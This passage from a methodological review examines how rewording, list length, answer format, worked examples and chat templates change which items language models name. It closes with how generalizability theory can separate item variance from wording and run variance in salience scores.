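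A paraphrase set can also change the wording too little. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used five paraphrases of each of its writing instructions and found that its results were robust to them. The paraphrases mostly replaced phrases such as "You'll be given a text" with "A text will be provided to you", and barely changed the words that described the task. A set like this tests whether a model is sensitive to the phrasing around the task description. It provides much less evidence about whether the model would produce the same items if "name" were replaced with "list", or "important" with "serious".

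### Brand recommendations

Jack and colleagues ran the largest test of rewording on open lists to find out whether companies that track brands in AI answers can rely on a small, fixed set of prompts. They took about 20 questions that a buyer might ask, with about five variants of each, and ran every variant 20 times on three model settings, for a total of about 6,000 paraphrase runs. The settings were GPT-5.4 mini at low and high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

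For the rerun baseline, the researchers ran 50 prompts 30 times each in each setting within a single day. They used the same three settings plus Sonnet at high effort, for another 6,000 runs.

| Lists compared | Average Jaccard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, same setting | 0.50 to 0.61 | not reported |
| Same prompt, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | not reported |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 0.215 to 0.361 |
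| Added region or language | 0.138 | 0.080 to 0.201 |
| Added specificity | 0.133 | 0.090 to 0.185 |
| Region, language and specificity together | 0.135 | 0.098 to 0.175 |

Cosmetic rewording reduced the Jaccard similarity between brand lists to 47% to 58% of its value in reruns, depending on which setting supplies the baseline. At these levels, two lists of equal length would share about 45% of their brands after a rewording, compared with 67% to 76% in reruns. Adding constraints reduced the similarity to 22% to 27% of the rerun value. That range excludes modifier swaps, such as "CRM" to "AI CRM", for which the paper gives no separate result.

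Adding a constraint changes the question, so only the cosmetic result bears on whether salience survives a paraphrase. The rerun baseline came from a different set of prompts, which could explain part of the drop. *Ask Again* includes topic, prompt length and subjectivity in its model of list instability, and any of these could differ between the two sets. The gap would disappear only if the rerun baseline for the 20 questions were as low as 0.29. This seems unlikely for questions as ordinary as "best CRM", but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported 21 to 32 percentage points.

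The baselines are also odd. For GPT-5.4 mini, low-effort and high-effort answers to the same prompt had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59, but reruns at the same effort level had a similarity of only 0.50 at low effort and 0.54 at high effort. Agreement between two conditions should not exceed the average agreement within them, except by chance. Jack and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have calculated the figures in different ways, or the runs may not have been fully independent. The discrepancy of about 0.07 is too small to account for the whole effect of rewording.

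Web search is one possible explanation of the effect. Every model could search the web, so a new wording could lead to a different search, different pages and therefore different brands. Even when the prompt stayed the same, the sets of websites the models retrieved had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.40 to 0.74. The paper argues that search amplifies sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't report how much the websites changed between paraphrases, which would be the most direct evidence.

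In Jack and colleagues' table, Sonnet at high effort had the most stable websites, but its recommendations were slightly less stable than at low effort, at 0.59 against 0.61. This contradicts their supporting claim that the setting with the most stable websites also had the most stable recommendations. The broader pattern does fit their argument, since Sonnet was more stable than GPT-5.4 mini on both measures. The figure of 0.288 is a poor guide to free-association studies, which normally involve no search. A model that answers without search could be more or less sensitive to wording.

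Jack and colleagues report that higher reasoning effort changed agreement between paraphrases by no more than 0.05 in either direction. This result is for GPT-5.4 mini only, because they did not run the paraphrases on Sonnet at high effort. Agreement between reruns was 0.04 higher with more effort for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.02 lower for Sonnet. They suggest that reasoning makes answers more consistent when there is one correct answer, as in mathematics, but not when many brands would be reasonable answers.

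The paper also reports lower agreement between two cosmetic paraphrases (0.288) than between two different companies' models on the same prompt (0.33). These data can't show that rewording a question matters more than switching to another company's model, because 0.33 lies inside the interval for the cosmetic result and comes from the other set of prompts.

All four authors work for Unusual, a company in the same market as the brand trackers they criticise. They conclude that prompt-by-prompt mention counts are an unstable unit of measurement, and that companies need a different unit more than they need more prompts. Their data support a narrower claim. They compared individual lists and did not report whether the most frequently included brands stayed the same across wordings, although they could have checked this with their 20 runs per variant. A brand could lead under every wording while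 the names below it changed, and averaging over several wordings would then work reasonably well.

### Choosing genes from a table

A model can return the same list every time it is given the same prompt, yet return a completely different list when the prompt changes. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. The table showed how much each gene's activity differed between the two tissues (the effect size) and the strength of the statistical evidence for that difference. The models had to pick the 20 most promising genes from 127 borderline cases. Because the prompt supplied the candidates, the task tests selection, not salience.

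Each model answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, and the answers hardly varied between runs. In the one ranking task for which the paper gives rerun figures, all three models had a Jaccard similarity of 1. Riasat then compared two prompts that one passage calls semantically equivalent:

| Model | Jaccard between the two prompts | Genes in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
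| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Because agreement between reruns was about 1, these values are also the shares of agreement that remained after rewording. But the two prompts were not equivalent. One instruction was to use both effect size and statistical evidence, and the other was to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat acknowledges that this difference in emphasis may have changed the task.

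Gemini's change may therefore have been appropriate. On an earlier prompt with the same balanced instruction, its list matched the 20 genes with the strongest statistical evidence, so it seems to have given no weight to effect size until a prompt put effect size first. GPT-5.2's list for that earlier prompt included only five of those 20 genes. It may already have been giving effect size more weight, which would have left its list less room to change.

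Claude's perfect agreement is more worrying, because two different criteria would usually pick at least some different genes out of 127. On another ranking prompt, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. The paper doesn't report whether Claude's lists for these two prompts were valid, but a model that made little use of the table could easily return the same names whatever the instruction.

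Since the table is fixed, a program could rank the genes by each criterion and calculate how much the two lists should overlap. That figure would be a better benchmark than 1, but the paper doesn't include it. The paper also doesn't compare the lists from the two prompts that shared a balanced instruction and differed only in a few output rules, which would have been a cleaner test of wording.

### Describing alien creatures

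*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested rewording on current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten models described creatures from other planets, and three other models judged whether each of ten features, such as body symmetry or means of movement, departed from what is typical of animals on Earth. The number of departures gives a score from 0 to 10. The benchmark scores models on novelty, so it is more relevant to comparing models than to identifying which items are salient to one model.

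The baseline wording was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet", followed by a request for a detailed description. The researchers wrote five alternatives by hand and avoided words that suggest strangeness, such as "extraterrestrial", or narrow the category, such as "animal". Each model produced 30 descriptions for the baseline and 10 for each alternative.

The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 across the 15 possible pairs, with a median of 0.75. The average difference between a model's two scores ranged from 0.49 to 2.38 points, with a median of 1.21. Before collecting the data, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had decided to call a pair stable if the correlation was at least 0.9 and the average difference no more than 1 point, and only one pair met both criteria.

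| Change from the baseline wording | Average score of the ten models | Average difference from the baseline | Rank correlation with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.10 | – | – |
| A: "organism", "a planet other than Earth" | 6.48 | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| B: asks for the description directly | 4.28 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| C: "living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | 5.50 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
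| D: "what it looks like and how it lives" | 4.55 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| E: "envision", "alien world" | 4.34 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The differences reveal shifts in score that the correlations miss. Wording A raised every model's score, by 2.38 points on average, but mostly preserved the ranking. A researcher who had used A for one model and the baseline for another could have mistaken the effect of the wording for a large difference between the models. Wording E shifted scores only slightly but had the worst agreement on the ranking.

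Only wordings A and C replaced "creature", and only they mentioned Earth. Every model scored higher under both than under the baseline. "Organism" and "living being" include plants and microbes, while "creature" suggests an animal, so these words may have changed the question. Mentioning Earth could also prompt a contrast with it. The study can't separate these explanations because A and C changed several words at once. Wording D draws attention to how the creature lives, so models might include features they would otherwise leave out. This could affect scores because the judges count a missing feature as typical of Earth.

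Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Descriptions by the same model under the baseline wording had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on average. With 30 descriptions for one wording and 10 for the other, sampling alone would produce an average difference of about 0.5. Wording B's difference of 0.49 is therefore no larger than would be expected from a rerun.

By a similar calculation, rerunning the same wording with samples of these sizes would give a correlation of only about 0.85 to 0.9, so the threshold of 0.9 would have been hard to reach even if rewording had no effect. Dividing the median of 0.75 by 0.85 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.88. This rough estimate, from ten models, suggests that rewording leaves most of the ranking unchanged. The scores themselves are less dependable, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen advise against comparing scores or rankings from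 different wordings.

### The missing test on word associations

Two searches of a preprint archive found no study that reworded a free-association or category-listing instruction and compared the items models named. The searches did not cover journals or the wider web, so such a study may exist. The climate study by Peter and colleagues comes closest in design. It uses 64 wordings of an open question, but deliberately mixes near-synonyms with changes of meaning.

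The published association studies can't easily replace a direct test of rewording. Abramski and colleagues and Schiekiera and colleagues each used one wording, but their studies also differed in list length and examples, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of wording. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* varied the model's assigned occupation, the temperature and the target list length in an animal-listing task, but didn't test paraphrases of the instruction.

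France and Albinsson tested two versions of a word-association instruction. The basic version asked the model for four adjectives or phrases about a city. The other added a sentence telling it to be creative and to think about the city's good and bad aspects, "attractions, sights, and events". They collected about 173 responses for each combination of city, model, temperature and prompt, and pooled the word associations with responses from two sentence-completion tasks in their analysis.

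The extra sentence added about 367 different words per set of responses, while raising the temperature by a full point added about 352 in the same analysis. The extra sentence also reduced the ten most common words' share of the total by about 11 percentage points. An instruction can therefore spread a model's answers as much as a large change in temperature, which would tend to lower the inclusion frequencies of the leading words. These changes don't show that the measurement is unreliable, because the sentence added a mention of attractions and events rather than paraphrasing the instruction. The study doesn't report how many words, or what share, appeared under both prompts.

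A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take a few hundred cues from the "LLM World of Words" and pair the original instruction with rewordings that independent judges accept, such as "Give the first three words that you think of". Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are open models, so the same versions should still be available. The researchers would also have to rerun the original wording, because nobody outside the project knows the temperature used for the published counts.

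## Changing list length, answer format and examples

Researchers who prompt a model for a list also have to choose how many items to request, what format to use, and whether to include a sample answer. They often choose for convenience, because a program can easily split a comma-separated line and a sample answer discourages the model from adding an introduction. But all three choices are part of the prompt, so any of them can change which items the model names.

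### Three items or ten

Two prompts might ask for the world's biggest problems and differ only in whether they request three or ten. The model chooses its first item before it has written anything, so only the requested number can make that item differ. A request for ten might lead it to work through the subject systematically and start with "poverty", while a request for three might lead it to start with "climate". Each later choice also depends on the items already listed, so a small difference at the start can grow.

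*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* found this kind of dependence in lists of animals. The models tended to name several animals of one kind, such as sea animals, before switching to another. The researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce, and looked at the 25 strongest. The fewer unnamed animals from the current group were among them, the more likely the model was to switch. In three of the four models tested this way, this count predicted switches better than the total number of unnamed animals left in the group. Altering the internal activity could also push a model towards a chosen group, which suggests that the activity helps to determine the list.

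Longer lists contain more items whose appearance depends on the items before them. If "crocodile" comes ninth in a list, this may have as much to do with the reptiles before it as with how readily the model names crocodiles.

To test whether the requested length changes the leading items, a researcher can run the three-item and ten-item prompts many times and cut each ten-item list to its first three items. If the requested length makes no difference, a cut list and a list from the three-item prompt should overlap as much as two lists from the same prompt do. Cutting the lists can't create a difference, because a model that writes from left to right produces the first three items before it reaches the fourth.

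To find where any difference arises, the researcher can also compare first-mention shares. A gap there must come from the number in the instruction. The researcher can then compare the second items in only the runs that begin with "climate". If these differ between the prompts, the number also affects later choices, even when the first item is the same. With 400 runs of each prompt, the margin of error for a difference between two shares near 0.5 is about 0.07.

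If a prompt asking for a longer list gives the same first three items as a prompt asking for three, the longer list is the better choice because it also gives some information about weaker items. If the first three items differ, scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable, even after the longer lists are cut to three.

### One list of ten and ten runs of one item

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) distinguishes three ways to collect several answers from a model. In parallel sampling, each answer comes from a separate run, so the answers are independent. In enumeration, the model writes several answers in one pass, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. In iterative sampling, the researcher shows the model its list so far and asks for one more, so each new answer also depends on the earlier ones.

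It also allows repeats, which a list normally doesn't. The invented probabilities for "sea" from the temperature example show how much this matters. Suppose the model writes three different words, and after each one the probabilities of the remaining words scale up to total 1.

| Word | Share of one-word runs | Inclusion frequency in three-word lists |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| ocean | 0.15 | 0.69 |
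| beach | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| waves | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| salt | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"Water" is twelve times as frequent as "salt" in the one-word runs but only about three times as frequent in the lists, even though the model's relative preferences are the same. Real models may not follow the scaling rule, and a departure from the right-hand column would show that naming one word changes the relative chances of the others. After "beach", for example, a model might become more likely to write "sand" than "whale".

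Experiments with stated probabilities suggest that models do treat lists differently. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gave GPT-4o a distribution to draw from, such as equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5, and varied how many draws the model had to return per answer. The table gives the total variation distance between the pooled answers and the target distribution, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

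| Target | 1 draw per answer | 2 draws | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Two options, 70% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Five options, unequal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer every time when it returned one draw per response. When it returned five numbers at once, each number appeared almost exactly equally often across the 40 lists, which would hardly ever happen with 200 independent draws. The researchers conclude that the model switches from sampling to counting once the list is long enough to reproduce the requested distribution.

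This experiment doesn't measure salience, because the prompt stated the target, but it shows that a model can compose a list as a whole. A model may similarly choose a list of ten world problems for balanced coverage. The tenth problem would then be there to fill a gap, and the model might almost never name it first.

*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random numbers, also compared asking for a single number with asking for a list. Lists of 10 brought the numbers closer to the intended distribution for the more capable models, but lists of 35 undid part of the gain for some of them. OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, benefited at both lengths. The researchers limited lists to 35 numbers because models consistently skipped numbers or stopped early in longer ones. If word lists fail in the same way, items that would appear late in a list will be mentioned less often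 for reasons unrelated to their salience.

Separate single-choice runs can miss weaker options almost completely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose a destination for flights from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 single-choice runs returned Chicago O'Hare, and the researchers report that 300 such runs find at most two destinations. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution, one answer covered 35 destinations. However, that answer is the model's estimate of how choices are spread, which doesn't measure how readily it names each airport.

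Open-ended requests for a metaphor show the same pattern. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) sorted 750 responses from 15 models by the image they used. Most responses gave a single metaphor, but some gave several, typically after an introduction such as "here are a few metaphors". Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in these longer responses, though "river" dominated in both kinds. Only five models ever gave several metaphors, none of them among the five OpenAI models, and one did so in 86% of its responses. A researcher who pooled all the responses could conclude that the models giving several metaphors have more varied associations, when part of the difference is that they gave longer answers to the same request.

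One-item runs are therefore best for measuring what a model names first, and lists are best for finding weaker associations. Reports of a salience score should state which method produced it.

### How fluency studies set the length

Studies of models have replaced the time limit of human fluency tasks in different ways. *Signatures of semantic search* asked for as many animals as possible and cut off the output at 200 tokens. If an animal and its comma take three tokens on average, this limit allows about 65 animals. Animals with long names use more tokens, so the limit can shorten some lists more than others.

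*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* gave ChatGPT-4o the same instructions as 81 students, including an unenforced one-minute limit for listing animals. The study also asked for alternative uses for a shoe and a fork, with a nominal limit of three minutes. ChatGPT gave 43.8 uses on average, compared with 19.1 for the more creative half of the students and 12.2 for the less creative half, so the time limit in the prompt did not keep the model's lists to human length. If its animal lists were similarly long, its inclusion frequencies would be higher than people's for that reason alone.

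*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* based the target lengths for the models' lists on those of 82 people who had named animals for three minutes. It found that people moved further in meaning from one animal to the next than GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and covered a wider range overall. The lists were similar in length, so length can't easily explain these differences.

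Random target lengths are less suitable for measuring one model's salience profile, because two sets of runs could give different results just from having different lengths. Suppose "crocodile" appears in 20% of lists with 20 animals and 60% of lists with 40. Its inclusion frequency is 0.4 if half the runs have each length, but 0.5 if three-quarters have the longer one. Using the same set of lengths in every condition, or scoring only the first 20 animals, would prevent such differences.

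The study also told the models to play people in 30 occupations before listing animals, to get more varied answers. With eight temperatures, this gives 240 conditions per model. An average over all of them mixes the personas together, so a high score for "cow" could come mostly from a few personas.

A fixed count is simpler. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) asked for exactly ten nouns connected with a cue. That count would suit a study of free association, but the paper also asked the model to make the nouns as different from each other as possible. This request would not suit such a study, because the obvious second association may be a bad answer if it resembles the first.

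### Commas, lines, JSON and prose

The answer format affects the text immediately before each item. In a comma-separated list, the model writes "war" directly after "climate" and a comma. In JSON it may have to write a label such as "problem" first, and in prose it may have begun a sentence with "The most urgent threat is". Each beginning favours some continuations over others. Many models also use different tokens for a word at the start of a line and the same word after a space, so even replacing commas with line breaks changes the tokens they choose between.

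Formats also differ in how much the model writes before giving an answer. In a JSON template, putting the "reason" field before the "item" field makes the model write its justification before its answer rather than after. Some services also guarantee valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the syntax, so requesting JSON from them changes the sampling as well as the prompt.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing one-word answers with prose answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh then removed the one-word instruction and recorded the first answer the model settled on in each reply.

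| Category | Leading answer | One-word replies | Free replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 94% | 95% |
| Flower | rose | 93% | 85% |
| Fruit | apple | 83% | 84% |
| Colour | blue | 81% | 77% |

These leading answers barely depend on the format. The main exception is categories whose members have full names. For example, 59% of one-word answers for a painter were "Picasso", while free replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first. A one-word limit favours painters known by a single name, and would presumably favour "inequality" over "antibiotic resistance" in a list of world problems.

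The percentages pool all 105 models, so they can't show whether each model kept its own preferences. Parikh also ranked the models by how unusual their answers were compared with other models' answers, and the rankings from the two formats correlated at only 0.58. Within the one-word format, rankings from two random halves of the categories typically correlated at 0.87. Free replies may be noisier, which would account for some of the gap. Even so, the format seems to matter more for comparing models than for finding the most common answers.

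In an earlier pilot, Parikh used embeddings to measure differences between models' free-form answers. ERNIE 4.5 stood out as the most unusual model, but the distance turned out to come from its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it was more conventional than most. A study that compares whole texts across formats could make the same mistake on a larger scale, treating differences in length and formatting as differences in content.

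Writing before answering may also change the answers. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning off, a model's answers were on average about a third less common among the other models, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with it on. Parikh varied a model setting rather than the answer format, but the result gives some reason to expect that a "reason" field could shift answers towards the obvious ones.

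Wording had a much larger effect than format in at least one category. "Name a gemstone" produced "diamond" in 30% of answers, while asking for "a precious stone" produced it in 88%. The second figure comes from only 44 of the models.

Trivial changes to the layout of the prompt may have little effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* varied the spacing, punctuation and opening words of opinion-survey questions. If these details had changed GPT-4o's answers, the answers would have been more varied when pooled across versions. Pooling raised their entropy, a measure of variety, by an average of only 0.002 nats. Changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question raised it by 0.417 nats. However, the questions had fixed options, and the layout changes did not alter the answer format.

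Comparing the published list studies can't show how results change between commas, lines and JSON. *Signatures of semantic search* used commas and *Comparing Semantic Navigation* used one animal per line, but they also differ in models, list lengths and personas.

A controlled test would ask for the same five items in all four formats and change only the sentence about layout. Before coding, a program should strip the commas, brackets and labels so that whoever sorts the answers can't tell which list format an item came from. Prose is harder because someone has to extract the items first. Researchers could measure how much error this step adds by converting some of the list answers into sentences and extracting those items too. As with refusals, they should report failures separately for each format.

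### Near-empty prompts and the chat template

Chat software wraps each message in a *chat template*, fixed text that most users don't see and that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Kwon and Zou removed the template and any explicit subject to see what models write when almost nothing constrains them.

They tested 16 open models from four families, with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000. Every text continued one of 36 short openings, chosen at random from six styles with six openings each:

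| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational | "Actually," |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's break this down." |
| Statement of intent | "I want to talk about something." |
| Question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Academic exposition | "This article presents" |
| Punctuation only | "?" |

Without a chat template, models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. This happened in 6.8% of the texts, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Kwon and Zou cut each of these texts off where the repetition began, then used GPT-OSS-120B to give each text a subject label such as "mathematics". After they removed texts without a usable label, 123 categories covered 98.6% of the data.

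The families had distinct preferences. The last column of the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between subject shares from two halves of the openings, averaged over ten random splits.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Distinctive content | Divergence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | competition-style algorithms | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | religion (4.6%) | 0.071 |
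| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | literature (9.1%) | 0.053 |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | multiple-choice exam questions | 0.056 |

Religion made up 2.6% of Qwen's texts, 1.9% of Llama's and under 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. The model families also differed within subjects. DeepSeek's programming texts favoured the old language Fortran, while Llama and Qwen mostly wrote about Python. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts and 27.6% of Llama's as advanced or expert. The gap was smaller when Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the texts.

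One of the models under study had assigned the subject labels, so Kwon and Zou had two other models label a sample of about 33,000 texts. Each pair of labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of the texts and often disagreed over neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology. The broad pattern held, and all three labelled more than half of GPT-OSS's output as programming or mathematics.

Kwon and Zou take the low divergences between halves as evidence that the choice of openings within a style hardly matters, but another comparison in their paper makes this less clear. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differed by about 0.06, while two halves of the openings differed by 0.075 for the GPT-OSS family. Both comparisons had about 16,000 texts on each side. Changing the openings therefore altered the mix of subjects at least as much as switching models did. The openings are varied enough to show that GPT-OSS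 writes more about programming than Llama, but small differences between two related models could easily depend on which openings a researcher chose.

With 123 categories and 16,000 texts per half, chance alone should produce a divergence of roughly 0.003, far below the reported values. But some programs return the square root of the divergence. If the software used here did so, the chance level would be about 0.05, and the openings would have had little effect. Randomly splitting the texts from each opening and recalculating the figure would provide a rerun baseline and settle this.

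The splits also don't capture differences between opening styles, the largest known source of variation, because each half contained three openings from every style. When Kwon and Zou looked at the styles separately, mathematics and programming ranked near the top for conversational, step-by-step and punctuation-only openings, while academic openings produced more medicine and biology. That is a reasonable response to "This study analyzes", which reads like the start of a research abstract. The 27.1% of GPT-OSS texts about programming is an average over six equally weighted styles and would change with a different mix.

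Kwon and Zou tested the chat template with a different prompt, "Write a metaphor about time", using 14 models and 50 runs each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the answers also included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, and their embeddings were more spread out when plotted. The plot and examples suggest a large effect, but the paper gives no number for its size, and one prompt can't show how far it generalizes.

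The template can also change the task. When a chat model receives "Let's think step by step." as a user's message, it often asks what the user wants to think about. Without the template, it treats the same words as the beginning of a document and continues them. The subject preferences in the main dataset come from these continuations. The metaphor test doesn't show whether GPT-OSS would also favour programming when a user asks it to write about anything it likes.

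Studies that measure salience in open models should report whether they used the chat template and whether they included a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Signatures of semantic search* used each model's own template and no system prompt. Users of closed chat models usually can't remove the template, so their scores are not directly comparable with those collected from an open model without a template.

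### Examples in the prompt

A worked example can affect which answers a model gives, as well as how it formats them. In the "LLM World of Words" example, "sea: water, beach, sun", all three answers are concrete nouns, so the model may become less likely to answer "deep", "swim" or "blue", which are also good associations. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* instead stated in its instructions that only nouns were allowed, so anyone who reads the prompt can see the restriction.

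Words in the example may also reappear in the answers. If the example contains "beach", a model may be more likely to give it as an answer to "holiday" or "sand". This would be harder to spot than the stray "input" and "output" that Abramski and colleagues found among Mistral's responses, because "beach" is a sensible answer to "holiday" even without the example.

A model is less likely to copy an example from outside the category being tested. The fluency prompt in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* illustrated the task with trees (oak, poplar and fir) before asking for animals or for fruit and vegetables. A model is unlikely to list "oak" as an animal, but the example might still lead it to give short, common names and avoid ones like "blue-ringed octopus".

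Five versions of the association prompt could separate these effects:

| Version | Example | Effect it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sea: water, beach, sun | – |
| Removed | none | having an example at all |
| New content | kitchen: pan, stove, sink | the particular words |
| New parts of speech | sea: deep, swim, salty | imitation of grammar |
| New order | sea: sun, water, beach | order within the example |

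All five versions should describe the layout in words. Otherwise, removing the example would also remove the only instruction about commas, which could itself change the answers. With 200 cues and 100 runs per cue, the five versions would require 100,000 answers from each model, about 8% of the number in the original dataset.

The sea and kitchen versions can act as controls for each other. If the words in an example reappear in the answers, "beach" should be more frequent with the sea example and "pan" with the kitchen one. With cues such as "holiday" and "dinner", this comparison would reveal copying that looks like a normal association. To check for effects on part of speech, the researcher can compare the share of nouns between versions. The new-order version tests whether first-mention shares favour words like the one that opens the example. In each case, the difference has to exceed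 the variation between reruns of the same version.

The order of the examples matters only when a prompt contains several. Suppose one example pairs things that occur together ("sea: beach"), another gives opposites ("hot: cold") and a third names a category ("oak: tree"). If a model follows the last example most closely, "small" should become a more common answer to "big" when the opposites come last. Three examples have only six possible orders, so a researcher can test them all. With more examples, a researcher can draw a new random order for each run, which stops any one order from biasing the average. But the runs will then vary more than reruns with a fixed order, so the baseline should use random orders too.

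The closest experimental evidence comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, which placed 20 shuffled examples before its random-draw tasks. The examples followed the target distribution, so for a fair coin they contained equal numbers of heads and tails. They reduced the average distance from the target only from 0.52 to 0.50, and slightly increased it for the coin. Varied examples evidently don't make GPT-4o's separate answers much more varied.

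This result doesn't rule out an effect of examples on associations. The random-draw prompts already listed every permitted answer, so their examples introduced no new words, whereas an association example such as "sea: water, beach, sun" adds three. The experiment also didn't test the effect of example order.

Swapping one example for another would give only a rough estimate of the influence of examples in general, since "kitchen" might have an unusually strong or weak effect. With the same 200 runs, testing ten examples of the same type 20 times each would give a better estimate than testing two examples 100 times each.

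## How much of the score belongs to the model

Changing the seed, wording, list length, format or example can shift a salience score. Testing these changes one at a time shows which ones matter, but researchers also need to know how large the effects are compared with the differences the study is meant to measure. *Generalizability theory* provides a way to make this comparison by dividing the variance of the scores among its sources. Researchers can also use the result to predict how reliable the scores would be with more wordings or more runs.

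*Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (Brennan, 2003) traces the core of generalizability (G) theory to technical reports that Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam wrote in 1960 and 1961. They worked on tests of people, where a score can depend on the rater and the task as well as on the person. For a language model, wordings, formats and runs take the place of tasks and raters.

### Splitting the variance

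The method works best with a *crossed* design, in which the researcher combines every wording with every format and every model, and runs each combination several times. The simplest version has one model and one format. Suppose a researcher has a fixed list of 20 world problems and runs ten wordings of the question ten times each. Every run gives each problem a 1 if the model named it and a 0 if not, which makes 2,000 values. They can differ for four reasons:

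- The model names some problems more readily than others (item variance).
- Some wordings lead to longer lists, which raises the scores of all problems (wording variance).
- Some wordings favour particular problems, as "urgent" might favour war (item-by-wording variance).
- Runs of the same wording differ by chance (residual variance).

Only the item variance is what the researcher wants to measure. To estimate all four, the researcher first calculates a *mean square* for each source. This is a measure of spread, scaled so that all four would be about equal if nothing but chance separated the runs. Subtracting one mean square from another then removes the part that comes from other sources. Here are invented results:

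| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 6.20 | (6.20 − 0.20) / 100 | 0.060 |
| Wording | 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.20) / 200 | 0.002 |
| Item by wording | 0.20 | (0.20 − 0.10) / 10 | 0.010 |
| Residual | 0.10 | – | 0.100 |

Each divisor is the number of values averaged, which is 100 for an item (one per run), 200 for a wording (20 items in ten runs), and ten for one item under one wording. An estimate can fall below zero if the true component is small, and researchers then usually set it to zero.

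A rewording could raise the score for war and lower the score for poverty by the same amount. That effect would appear only in the item-by-wording component, so a wording component near zero doesn't show that wording is harmless. For a similar reason, *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses both the average effect of each prompt and the interactions between prompts and models to support its claim that the choice among three types of prompt matters little.

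### From components to a coefficient

The generalizability coefficient compares the item variance with the error that remains after averaging. In the formulas below, I, W, IW and E are the item, wording, item-by-wording and residual components, w is the number of wordings, and r is the number of runs per wording.

Relative coefficient = I / (I + IW/w + E/(w × r))

Absolute coefficient = I / (I + W/w + IW/w + E/(w × r))

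The relative coefficient suits claims about the order of the items, and the absolute coefficient suits claims about their level. They parallel the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the intraclass correlation. The absolute coefficient can't exceed the relative one, but the gap is often modest. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) includes a teaching example, about people rather than models, in which the absolute coefficient is 0.68 and the relative one is 0.74.

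Because w and r appear in the formulas, a researcher can replace them with the numbers for a study that nobody has run yet. Measurement specialists call this projection a *decision study*. The invented components give these results:

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
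| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Increasing the number of runs of one wording from 100 to 1,000 raises the relative coefficient by only 0.01, while spreading the original 100 runs over five wordings raises it by 0.10.

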